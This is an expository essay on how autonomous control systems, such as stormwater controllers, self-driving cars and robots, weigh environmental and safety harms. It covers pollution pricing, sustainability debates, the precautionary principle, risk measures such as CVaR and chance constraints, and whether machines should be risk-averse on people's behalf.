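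English water companies have to publish how often and for how long their sewers overflow, and the total for 2023 was 3.6 million hours. Giakoumis and Voulvoulis (2026) argue in *The pollution load of combined sewer overflows and risks to England's waterbodies* that these figures are poor guides to pollution or ecological risk. They estimate that the affected rivers and other waters received four times as much biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) from overflows in 2023 as from treated wastewater, though they also give a lower figure of nearly double. Even the lower figure would be hard to reconcile with the Environment Agency's view that overflows are not a main cause of poor water quality.

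These loads are estimates, however. The researchers used the amount of pollution each treatment works may legally discharge to calculate how much must have entered it, then divided that amount among the overflows according to how many hours each one spilled. Duration, the measure they criticise, is therefore an important input to their own results. Without measuring concentration during the spills, they could not have told controller A's dilute spills from controller B's dirty ones if both had lasted equally long.

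### A trial in automated rain gardens

In a recent trial, researchers at UNSW in Sydney measured how well rain gardens remove contaminants from water. Rain gardens are planted beds of soil that filter runoff before it reaches a river. The researchers added sensors and automatic controls that respond to weather forecasts, and compared the results with conventional beds. Sustainability Matters' *Smart stormwater system removes harmful pollutants* reports that the automated system removed almost 90% of many organic contaminants, up from around 76%. The share that got through fell from about 24% to a little over 10%, a cut of more than half. This is a large gain from better control of an existing kind of filter, but the result covers organic contaminants in the treated water, so we can infer little from it about flooding or about runoff that arrives when a bed is already full.

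Most evidence from whole cities still concerns overflow volume. South Bend, Indiana, installed 120 sensors and actuators that reallocate space in its sewers from moment to moment. The EPA reports that the programme ended dry-weather overflows and cut total overflow volume by more than 70%, or roughly 1 billion gallons a year. Because this is a comparison over time, changes in rainfall or other repairs may account for some of the difference. A cut that large almost certainly reduced pollution too, but the volume figures do not show by how much.

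### Prices for carbon and spilled oil

Governments have put prices on some kinds of environmental damage, as they have on small risks of death through the value of a statistical life. The best known is the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. In 2023 the EPA put it at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. This figure depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future harm. The EPA used 2%, but its estimate was $340 at 1.5% and $120 at 2.5%. Small differences in the rate compound over time, so $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $226 today at 1.5%, but only $85 at 2.5%.

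In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that gave US government agencies a common set of monetary values for the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. The UK government bases its values on its emissions target rather than on an estimate of damage. It calculates the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet the target, which gave a central value of £241 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2020.

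A stormwater controller could use such a price directly. If pumping a basin's contents to a treatment plant takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the climate damage is 0.4 tonnes × $190 per tonne = $76. Pricing the sewage that would otherwise reach the river is much harder because its damage, unlike that of carbon dioxide, depends on where it is released. A tonne of sewage can be harmless in a large estuary and deadly in a small stream.

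For spilled oil, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a formula in its guidelines for assessing new safety rules. Fitted to the costs of past spills, it puts the cost of spilling V tonnes, in 2009 dollars, at

cost = 67,275 × V^0.5893

A measure that prevents spills is worth taking if it costs less than the expected cost of the spills it avoids. Analysts may multiply that avoided cost by a factor that reflects how much society prefers preventing spills to paying for them afterwards.

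Because the exponent is below 1, the cost per tonne falls as spills get larger. A one-tonne spill costs $67,275, while a 1,000-tonne spill costs about $3.9 million, or $3,900 a tonne. An autonomous tanker using this cost function would treat one 1,000-tonne spill as no worse than 59 one-tonne spills, although the large spill releases 17 times as much oil. That may be reasonable for clean-up bills, since sending out a crew and a boat has a fixed cost, but it is a poor measure of harm to a seabird colony that could survive any one of the small spills.

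The IMO's 2026 code for autonomous cargo ships does not appear to set an environmental target. As drafted, the voluntary code lists goals and functional requirements for tasks such as navigation and remote control, and aims to make autonomous ships as safe as conventional ones. Pollution limits remain in MARPOL, an existing IMO convention that applies to ships with or without a crew. For most modern tankers, MARPOL requires a hull design that would lose no more than 1.5% of the cargo on average in a collision or grounding. This limits the severity of an accident, but the drafts contained no limit on how often an autonomous ship may have one.

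Clean-up bills and compensation also leave out what people would pay to protect places and animals they will never see. Economists try to measure this with surveys. In an experiment published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The implied price per bird was about 90 times higher for the smallest group than for the largest. People seem to have been expressing general support for saving birds, so their answers don't give an engineer a usable price. Even a perfect survey would measure only what the birds are worth to people, and so would not address Singer's point.

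### Whether other gains can make up for a damaged river

Adding environmental harm to a cost function allows the controller to trade it for something else. With a suitable weight, enough dry basements will justify any amount of dead fish. Economists who defend this kind of trade in general hold a view called weak sustainability. Robert Solow gave an influential version in *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, a lecture from 1991. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

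1. People today owe future generations the chance to live at least as well as people do now.
2. How well future generations can live depends on everything they inherit, including machines, buildings and knowledge as well as rivers and forests.
3. More of one kind of inheritance can make up for less of another.
4. Damage to the environment is therefore acceptable if it comes with gains of equal or greater value.

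Supporters of strong sustainability, such as the economist Herman Daly, reject the third premise. They argue that man-made things often can't replace natural ones because the two have to work together. Daly's example is fishing, where more boats are useless once the fish have gone. Some natural systems also collapse once damage passes a threshold, and may never recover. Solow could reply that this is true of particular resources but not of most, and that a rule against any loss of nature would have prevented almost every city from being built. That is a sound objection to banning all losses, but it doesn't refute Daly's narrower claim that some things have no substitute, which Solow largely accepted for unique places.

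Anyone who follows Singer or Leopold will object to the first premise because it mentions only people. A dry basement doesn't benefit the dead fish or the river. The objection allows some trade-offs, since a policy that harms some animals may save many more. But it implies that a benefit to people can't simply cancel a harm to animals, just as paying one person doesn't compensate another.

A compromise is to offset environmental losses only with environmental gains. Since February 2024, England has required most new developments to increase the value of wildlife habitat by at least 10%, if necessary by creating habitat elsewhere. This works reasonably well for common grassland, but it would work badly for Monbulk Creek. The creek has the last platypuses in its wider catchment, and a new pond on the other side of Melbourne would not bring them back.

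The most workable approach is to separate harms that can be traded off from those that need fixed limits before setting any weights. A controller can accept a slightly cloudier river in exchange for a drier street, since the river will clear within days. It should not be able to trade away the last local population of a species or the oxygen that a river's fish need to survive. It is hard to decide which harms need fixed limits when nobody is sure where the thresholds are.

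### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws deal with that kind of doubt through the precautionary principle. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 is modest. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A stronger version has this form:

1. An action might cause serious or irreversible damage to the environment.
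2. Nobody can yet show that it will not.
3. Where both of these are true, people should not take the action until somebody shows that it is safe.
4. They should therefore not take it.

The third premise has some appeal, because a mistaken delay is often easier to correct than an extinction. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A stormwater operator faces this problem whenever a heavy storm approaches Monbulk Creek. Emptying a lake might drown young platypuses, but keeping it full might cause a flood that drowns more of them and carries sewage into the creek. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so the premise rules out both, even though the operator has to choose one before the rain arrives.

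One reply is to use the weaker Rio version, which only removes an excuse for delay and so can't forbid everything. But it doesn't help the operator choose between the two valve settings.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues for applying a strong precautionary principle only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing an option without that guarantee. They should then pick the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad. At least one option always meets this test, so the principle doesn't cause paralysis. These narrow conditions would rarely hold for the lake, because decades of rainfall records give the operator fairly good probabilities for most storms. The principle fits better with a decision about whether to put a new chemical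 in the water.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), keeps the principle broader but requires consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. If the mere possibility of drowned platypuses is enough to forbid emptying the lake, the mere possibility of a flood is enough to forbid keeping it full. The operator therefore has to demand better evidence of harm until at least one option is allowed. Steel would then choose the least costly of the precautions that work. This answers Sunstein but makes the principle much more like an ordinary comparison of risks.

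The EU's wastewater directive takes roughly this approach. It invokes the precautionary principle for micropollutants, which are traces of medicines and other chemicals that may do harm even at very low concentrations. Partly because removal is cost-effective at the largest treatment plants, the directive requires those plants to remove 80% of a set of indicator chemicals, with full compliance due by 2045. The burden of proof is reversed for smaller towns that discharge into sensitive waters, where governments must require the extra treatment unless a risk assessment shows no danger to people or the environment. Other smaller towns need the treatment only if an assessment finds a risk.

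## Building safety into the objective: weights, limits and worst cases

After engineers decide which harms to count and how to measure them, they still have to choose between policies whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the operators of a stormwater network are comparing three policies for heavy storms. All volumes are in thousands of cubic metres.

| Policy | Spill in a heavy storm | Average | Worst |
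|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing | 1 | 10 |
| B | 100 with probability 0.005, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 100 |
| C | always 2 | 2 | 2 |

Real networks spill on this scale. *From Rule-based to Agentic* reports simulations of a Chinese city's sewers in which flooding and overflows under conventional rules ranged from 25 to 208 per storm. Policy C might work by releasing a little water early in every storm to make room for the rest. A sensible operator could choose any of the three policies, and the standard methods for choosing select different ones.

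### The three paradigms

Wang and Chapman sort these methods into three overlapping paradigms. In the risk-neutral paradigm, engineers look for the policy with the lowest average cost:

minimise E[Z]

Z is the cost, here the volume spilled, and E[Z] is its average over all possible storms. An operator following this rule chooses B, which on average spills half as much as A and a quarter as much as C. The operator then accepts a spill of 100 about once in every 200 heavy storms.

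In the worst-case paradigm, engineers draw up a set W of disturbances that they think possible, and then prepare for the most harmful one:

minimise the maximum of Z over all disturbances in W

This rule picks C. It doesn't use probabilities, so it would reject B even if B's large spill had a one-in-a-trillion chance. The result depends heavily on what goes into W. If the engineers left out the few storms in which B fails, B's worst outcome would be zero and the rule would pick B. Wang and Chapman point out that the bounds of W must also not shift unexpectedly. Nobody can guarantee that for rainfall in a warming climate.

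The risk-averse paradigm, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, lies between the other two. One old version adds a multiple of the variance to the average:

minimise E[Z] + k × Var(Z)

Variance measures spread in both directions, so this formula penalises unusually small spills as well as unusually large ones. Wang and Chapman consider it unsuitable for floods for that reason. It can even give a better score to a policy that is worse in every storm. With k = 2, policy C scores 2. A policy that spills either nothing or 1.9, with equal chances, scores 0.95 + 2 × 0.9025 ≈ 2.76, so C ranks as the better policy even though it always spills more.

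Whether a machine ought to be risk-averse on other people's behalf is an ethical question. The mathematics only offers different ways of doing it.

### Chance constraints and value-at-risk

An operator who likes averages but fears large spills can keep the average as the objective and rule out policies that are too likely to end badly. A chance constraint does this:

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ ε

If the operator allows at most a 0.001 chance of spilling 20 or more, B fails, because its chance is 0.005. A and C both pass, and A has the lower average, so the operator picks A.

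Wang and Chapman are not quite consistent in how they classify chance constraints. They class them as risk-neutral, because a probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the bad event happens and 0 when it does not. But they also list "average cost subject to a probabilistic constraint" among the preferences that a risk-averse problem can express. A more important problem is that all chance constraints treat every outcome beyond the threshold alike. A policy that spilled 1,000 with probability 0.001 would pass this constraint, and one that spilled 20 with probability 0.002 would fail it, although the first spills 25 times as much on average.

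Value-at-risk (VaR) uses the same information the other way round. The engineer fixes a probability α and looks for the volume that a storm exceeds no more often than that:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 1%, the VaR is 10 for A and 2 for C. It is zero for B, because B spills nothing in 99.5% of storms. An operator who minimised VaR at this level would choose B even if its rare spill emptied the whole network into the river.

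Adding up separate VaRs can also understate the total risk. Suppose three towns on the same river each adopt policy B, and their large spills are independent. Each town has a VaR of zero, so a regulator who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. But the chance that at least one of them spills is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, so the VaR for the whole river is 100. VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of the whole can exceed the sum of the VaRs of the parts.

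### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst fraction α of cases. In the worst 1% of storms under B, half bring a spill of 100 and half bring none, so B's CVaR is 50. The CVaR is 10 for A and 2 for C, so an operator who minimises CVaR at the 1% level picks C.

The usual formula looks less intuitive:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over s of ( s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / α )

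*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026), a study of robots moving among obstacles, explains s as a trial threshold. If s is too low, many outcomes exceed it and the second term is large, and if s is too high, the first term is large. The sum is smallest when s equals the VaR. For B the VaR is zero, so the formula gives 0 + 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, as before. Engineers use this form because it turns finding a tail average into an ordinary minimisation.

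C is the best policy here under both CVaR and the worst-case rule, but B would be best under CVaR if the operator used a large enough tail. At α = 25%, B's CVaR falls to 2, the same as C's, and B is the best choice for any larger α. At α = 100%, CVaR is the average. Policy A is not the best at any α, so no setting of CVaR would lead to the policy chosen under the chance constraint. An engineer who sets α is therefore also choosing how much sewage reaches the river, though α may look like a technical setting.

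CVaR also takes a lot of computation. Wang and Chapman needed 136 hours on 30 processor cores to minimise it for a simulated stormwater system, compared with 10 minutes for exponential utility, an older risk-averse measure that roughly adds a multiple of the variance to the average. They had not written the code for speed, but much of the gap comes from the problem itself. Whether a storm ends up in the worst 1% depends on its total spill, so the best valve setting depends on how much water has already spilled as well as the current water level. The computer has to work out a setting for every combination of the two.

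### The price inside a limit

So far the operator has had only one kind of harm to consider. A car has to trade harm against performance, and its designers can do this with a weight or with a limit. A weighted sum puts both in the same formula:

minimise E[T] + w × E[H]

where T might be travel time, H the number of deaths and w the weight on each death. A limit keeps them apart. When the system makes a sequence of decisions, the result is a constrained decision process:

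minimise E[Σ c(xₜ, uₜ)] subject to E[Σ d(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ b

At each moment, c is the performance cost of taking action uₜ in state xₜ, and d is the harm. The limit b is the most harm the designers will allow in total.

Computers often solve such problems by turning the limit back into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusting it as they go. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the basic rule. Whenever the harm exceeds b, the computer raises the multiplier λ, and whenever there is room to spare, it lowers it:

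new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (harm − b))

When λ settles, it equals the performance the designers would gain by loosening the limit by one unit. Economists call this the shadow price. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise calls the multiplier the "price" of violating the constraint.

A limit on deaths therefore implies a price for a life, even if its authors meant to avoid setting one. Suppose that allowing one more death per billion trips would let cars drive slightly faster and save ten seconds a trip, and that time is worth $20 an hour. The saving over a billion trips is

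10 seconds × 1,000,000,000 = 2.78 million hours, and 2.78 million × $20 ≈ $56 million

By keeping the limit where it is, the regulator gives up $56 million of people's time to prevent one death. That is about four times the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life. Someone who trusts the department's figure will want to loosen the limit, but someone who thinks pedestrians should not bear extra risk to save passengers' time may find $56 million reasonable. The calculation gives them a specific figure to argue about, though it does not show where the limit came from.

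The shadow price changes with the limit. If loosening the limit saved only 2.6 seconds a trip, the implied value would match the department's. If the cars were already safer than the limit required, loosening it would save no time and the shadow price would be zero.

### When weights and limits give different policies

Ramirez and colleagues show that designers can replace a binding limit with a weight equal to its shadow price when the problem is convex. Roughly, this means that each further reduction in harm sacrifices at least as much performance as the last and that the options form a continuous range. The replacement often works in simpler cases too. Suppose the stormwater operator adds a penalty of w times the probability of spilling 20 or more. A then scores 1, B scores 0.5 + 0.005w, and C scores 2. Any w above 100 makes A the best option, as the chance constraint did.

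It fails for some policies that lie between A and B. Suppose policy D spills 5 with probability 0.10 and 100 with probability 0.003, for an average of 0.8. If the operator allows a large spill with probability up to 0.003, D is the best policy that complies. But D beats B only if w is above 150 and beats A only if w is below 67, so no weight selects it. An operator who tuned the weight would switch from B to A without ever finding D.

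A more surprising difference appears if the operator may choose at random. Under the original limit of 0.001, they could use B in one storm out of five and A in the rest. The chance of a large spill would then be exactly 0.001 and the average would fall from 1 to 0.9. This is better than A alone, and it is what the mathematics recommends when randomising is allowed. The shadow price of the limit is 100, which is also the weight at which A and B score the same. At that weight the formula is indifferent between them and gives no guidance on using B one time in five. (Residents might also have something to say about a network that draws lots before a storm.)

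*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a simple patrol task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. No fixed set of weights achieves this. With low weights on the regions, the robot spends half its time at the base and cannot give both regions their third. If one region has a higher weight than both the other region and the base, the robot stays there for ever. If all the weights are equal, every policy scores the same, whether or not it meets the requirements. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot is working. Each region's weight tracks how far the robot has fallen short there, and rises until the robot goes to that region.

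Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed weights make designers less accountable. A stated limit uses units that outsiders understand, so anyone can check whether the system meets it. A weight doesn't commit designers to any particular level of harm, so they can lower it to gain performance and describe the change as tuning. Weights can also take longer to get right. In one example, engineers who wanted at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero had to train it seven times before they found a weight that came close enough. These are good reasons to use limits where a requirement is fixed, but Ramirez and colleagues accept that they are weaker where people merely prefer less of something, such as noise or jolting.

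Sometimes no available action can meet a limit. A storm may be too large for any valve setting to handle, or a pedestrian may step out too close for the car to stop. A constraint alone then gives the car no reason to brake hard rather than not at all. One common solution is to let the controller exceed the limit by some amount ν, with a heavy penalty for doing so. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses a penalty proportional to ν². This works, but it brings back a weight, which matters most in the emergencies for which the designers wanted a limit.

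### Risk budgets over time

A limit on the risk of each decision does not by itself usefully limit the total risk. A car that decides what to do ten times a second makes 6,000 decisions on a ten-minute trip. If each one carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the risk for the trip is about 0.6%, which is far too high. To keep the risk for the whole trip to one in a million, the chance of a collision per decision would have to average no more than about one in 6 billion.

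Giving every decision an equal share would be wasteful, since a car on an empty road needs almost none of its allowance and could use it beside a crowded kerb. A risk budget sets the total and lets the system decide where to spend it. *DiffCVaR* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, states the requirement for a whole journey:

P(the robot is safe at every moment from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − ε

Enforcing the chance constraint directly is computationally intractable, so the method uses CVaR constraints instead. These are stricter, because CVaR is never lower than VaR. A stormwater policy whose CVaR over the worst 0.1% of storms is below 20 will always meet the 0.001 chance constraint, but some policies that meet the chance constraint would fail the CVaR test.

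A system needs to track its remaining budget to use it sensibly. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the remaining budget part of the robot's state. For each step the robot spends too close to an obstacle, the software deducts one unit and makes a small adjustment for the passage of time. Two robots in the same doorway may then act differently because one has already had several near misses.

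Budgets can create bad incentives near the end of the period. A sewer controller that is limited to four overflows a year and has three left in December has no incentive to avoid using them. It could also use all four in the week when fish are spawning. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues limit the effect of unused allowance by never letting a weight fall below zero, so a long run of good behaviour cannot justify an equally long run of bad behaviour.

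Chang and colleagues use a much shorter period. At most one of their simulated car's last five control steps may be bad. They prove that the car will still be safe at the end of the five steps if the bad step does not reduce the safety margin too much. With their settings, four good steps that each add at least 1 unit to the margin can offset a bad step that subtracts up to 3.8. The proof assumes that the car starts out safe and always has an available action that meets these conditions.

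### What caution costs

Caution can make the average outcome much worse. Over 200 heavy storms, policy C spills 400 and policy B spills an average of 100. An operator who chooses C to avoid the rare disaster can therefore expect to put four times as much polluted water into the river.

A robot that plans too cautiously can end up standing still. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how this happens. The robot's software predicts everywhere each nearby person might go. If the predictions are cautious enough, together they cover every way forward and the robot freezes. Better prediction of each person's movement doesn't fully solve the problem, because people in a crowd make room for one another. A robot whose model leaves this out will find no path even where people would step aside.

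Han and Zhu describe a similar fault in planners that judge each move by the worst future they have sampled. A single outlier can dominate the score and make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour, even when nearly all the other samples are harmless. Judging by the average can instead hide a dangerous future among many good ones, so Han and Zhu use CVaR as a compromise.

The main drawback of caution in cars is lost time. *Projected Attainable Speed Space* (2026) notes that current systems commonly drive conservatively to keep a safety margin and often lose efficiency as a result. Travel time is the clearest measure of this loss, but it is known only after the trip, so a car can't easily use it when deciding whether to pull out.

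Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, compared safety and progress at simulated junctions without traffic lights. A conventional learning method averaged 8.5 metres per second, but 21.1% of its runs ended in a violation, meaning a collision or a broken traffic rule. A method that switched to a backup policy whenever risk crossed a fixed threshold froze in 42.0% of runs and still had violations in 15.0%, so much of its caution did little to improve safety. The researchers' own method minimised risk in the worst 25% of outcomes and corrected the car's actions more strictly when the software's uncertainty was high. It had violations in 4.5% of runs, froze in 3.2%, and averaged 7.3 metres per second. Compared with the conventional method, it takes about two seconds longer to cover 100 metres, a small delay for removing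 nearly four-fifths of the violations.

Denser traffic raised the new method's violations to 7.9%, so it is not yet a finished driving system. Its training reward was −50 for a collision and +50 for an arrival, with smaller rewards at each step. Knox and colleagues criticised this kind of balance. Much of the method's safety has to come from the correction added on top.

Chang and colleagues tested their five-step budget in 300 simulated runs among pedestrians whom the car could locate only to within 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from everyone. The relaxed controller could exceed its safety limit for a penalty, while the strict one had to satisfy a CVaR limit at every step. The two budgeted versions switched from relaxed to strict when the budget ran out.

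| Controller | Success | Average closest approach | Average distance from planned path | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| Strict CVaR | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Budget, switching when no solution is found | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| Budget, switching when the margin shrinks | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

The strict controller kept almost twice the 5.8 metres of clearance that the researchers wanted, and a car that needs 11 metres may not be able to get past on a narrow street. The budgeted versions succeeded less often, by two to four percentage points, but they stayed closer to the planned path and took less than half the computing time. In a related set of runs with the same settings, they used the strict controller in under 3% of steps, which suggests that a car can use a less strict controller nearly all the time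 if it can detect when the strict one is needed.

The table makes the relaxed controller's driving look better than it was, because every column except the success rate leaves out failed runs, and a third of this controller's runs failed. The controller is also a weak baseline because it treated its noisy measurements as exact. Its low success rate is therefore evidence against ignoring uncertainty, but doesn't show much about whether CVaR is the best way to handle it.

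More caution sometimes improves performance as well. In simulations by He and colleagues, a robot with a safety limit reached its goal in 98.3% of runs, compared with 76.7% for a similar method without one, mainly because it crashed less often. The trade-off gets harder once the easily avoided crashes are gone. In the drone simulations of *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), the most risk-averse setting had the highest average survival rate, 97.6%, but used so much energy that it came last when survival and energy counted equally. Whether they should count equally depends on what the drones are carrying and who is below them.

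### Estimating rare events

All of these rules except the worst-case one need probabilities, and the probabilities that matter most are the hardest to estimate. Suppose the operator tests policy B in 100 heavy storms. There is a 61% chance that the large spill never happens, in which case B's estimated CVaR over the worst 1% is zero. If the spill does happen, the worst 1% of the record is a single storm with a spill of 100, so the estimate is 100. The true value is 50, which a record of this length can never produce.

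Checking a limit takes even longer. To be 95% confident that a policy's chance of a large spill is below 0.001, the operator would need about 3,000 storms in a row without one, which would take 300 years at ten heavy storms a year. *From Rule-based to Agentic* tested its controller on ten storms, enough to show that it cuts ordinary overflows but far too few to estimate the worst 1% of outcomes. The smallest improvement, 69%, came in the storm with the largest overflow under the old rules, so the average improvement may be a poor guide to worse storms.

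Engineers use simulation to make up for the shortage of storms, but the results are only as good as the simulator. Han and Zhu say their mathematical guarantees hold only if the model of how obstacles move is right. Their planner reached its goal in all 60 runs of their own simulated bottlenecks. On a public benchmark they had not designed, it succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 97% and 93% for two conventional planners. Measuring the tail also does not help much if the software measures it badly. In He and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that also limited CVaR collided in 24% of runs, compared with 15% for the method with no safety limit.

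Another approach is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable probabilities that are still believable, since the estimates may be wrong. If the chance of B's large spill might be as high as 0.02 instead of 0.005, its average could be as high as 2, and even an operator who cares only about averages has reason to prefer A. Wang and Chapman point out that CVaR already has this form. Minimising CVaR over the worst 1% is the same as minimising the average after an opponent has shifted the probabilities against the operator, without making any outcome more than 100 times as likely as estimated. Under B, the chance of a large spill would rise from 0.005 to 0.5, and the average would be 50. This gives a wide margin for estimates that are too low, but no protection against an event that the engineers left out of the model, because its estimated probability is zero and remains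 zero when multiplied by 100.

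## Should an autonomous system be risk-averse on people's behalf?

Better estimates would not settle which of the three stormwater policies is best, because an operator who knew every probability exactly would still have to decide whether to accept a worse average outcome to avoid a rare large spill. People facing similar choices in their own lives are often risk-averse. It is less clear that a machine should be risk-averse when other people bear the consequences, and the answer depends partly on how many such machines there are.

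### Two reasons to turn down a gamble

Many people would take £100 for certain rather than a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. They might do so because the first £100 would improve their lives more than the next £200, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal value. Or they might value every pound equally but dislike the possibility of getting nothing. Johanna Thoma (2022) calls this second attitude "pure" risk aversion in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

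An operator who goes to great lengths to avoid a large spill may not be risk-averse at all if a spill ten times as big does far more than ten times the damage. This matters to an engineer writing a cost function, because pure risk aversion is only the caution that remains once the function measures damage instead of volume.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, gives each outcome a utility u and weights it by its probability p:

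EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If £100 has a utility of 10 and £300 has a utility of 17, a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 17 = 8.5, so the certain £100 is the better choice. Expected utility theory therefore allows for the diminishing marginal value of money. Whether it also allows pure risk aversion depends on what utility means. Many economists treat utilities as whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices, so they can fit a cautious person by adjusting the numbers. But if utility measures how good an outcome is, the theory requires people to be risk-neutral about value itself. Thoma observes that designers of autonomous systems usually adopt this second reading. They assign a value to each outcome and build the system to maximise expected value, often without defending the resulting risk neutrality.

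Thoma tests this with an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first accident. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 lives on average, and diminishing marginal value is no reason to avoid it, because the third person's life matters as much as the first's. Yet Thoma thinks that many people, even with time to deliberate, would choose to save the one person for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. The intuition is stronger if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the average of 1.02 lives is still slightly higher than one.

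Lara Buchak, another philosopher, has developed a theory that permits the cautious choice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, explain how it works. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, after a risk function r has adjusted the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, the formula is

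REU = u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst))

where REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility and p is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak's working example is r(p) = p². The certain rescue scores 1, and the gamble scores

0 + 0.5² × (3 − 0) = 0.75

so the centre should save the one person. With r(p) = p, the formula gives 1.5, the ordinary expected utility. Someone who squares the probability doesn't believe that the chance of success is really 25%. They accept that it is 50% but give the possible improvement less weight.

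There is good evidence that people choose in ways that expected utility theory can't explain. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both decisions are about whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so anyone maximising expected utility would make both swaps or neither. This pattern may still be a mistake even though it is common, so a designer needs some other reason to build it into a machine.

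### The moral proxy problem

Thoma's other case involves a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. It is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two passengers comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths (0.002, compared with 0.003 for staying), but Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

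This is a less clear example of risk aversion than the rescue. Under Buchak's squared function, staying scores −1 + 0.997² = −0.0060 and changing lanes scores −2 + 2 × 0.999² = −0.0040, so the function favours changing lanes. It would favour staying only if the exponent were raised from 2 to about 480. A worst-case rule favours staying, and so does CVaR if the tail is small enough. An engineer instructed to make the car "risk-averse" therefore could not work out from that instruction alone whether the car should stay or change lanes.

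Thoma's main question is whose decision the machine is making. A self-driving car isn't morally responsible for what it does, so it acts as a proxy for some human. That could be the person who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the car's user or a human rescue coordinator, or somebody who controls many machines at once, such as a designer or regulator.

On the first view, the machine should do what a thoughtful person would do in that one situation, which most drivers will meet rarely or never. Thoughtful people differ in how cautious they are, and many are risk-averse, so the machine should be able to be risk-averse too.

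On the second view, the designer or regulator is choosing a rule for every such situation. If the rule covers 100 separate rescues, always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the gamble saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and it is actually about 0.04%, since the team would have to fail at least 67 times. Over 100,000 lane decisions, always staying kills 300 people on average, with about a 0.1% chance of fewer than 250 deaths. Always changing kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. Always staying looked cautious for one car, but it will almost certainly kill more people across the fleet.

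Thoma concludes that a machine acting for its user may need to be risk-averse, while one acting for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each decision. In the lane case, the risks one car faces don't depend on how the others are programmed, so a cautious user gains nothing from a fleet-wide rule and has no reason to endorse it. This differs from an ordinary coordination problem. If a common driving style prevents traffic jams, for example, every driver has a selfish reason to accept it.

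Thoma leaves open whether the user's or the designer's view is right. One reason to favour the user's view is that people can reasonably disagree about risk, and a company or government that imposes one attitude overrides the others. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet, especially if they have to live with the memory of it. A reason to favour the designer's view is that designers decide for the whole fleet and would have to ignore foreseeable deaths to think only about single cases. Luck also affects which users are involved in harm, since two owners may use identical cars in the same way and only one may meet a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of such cars should share responsibility for the harm.

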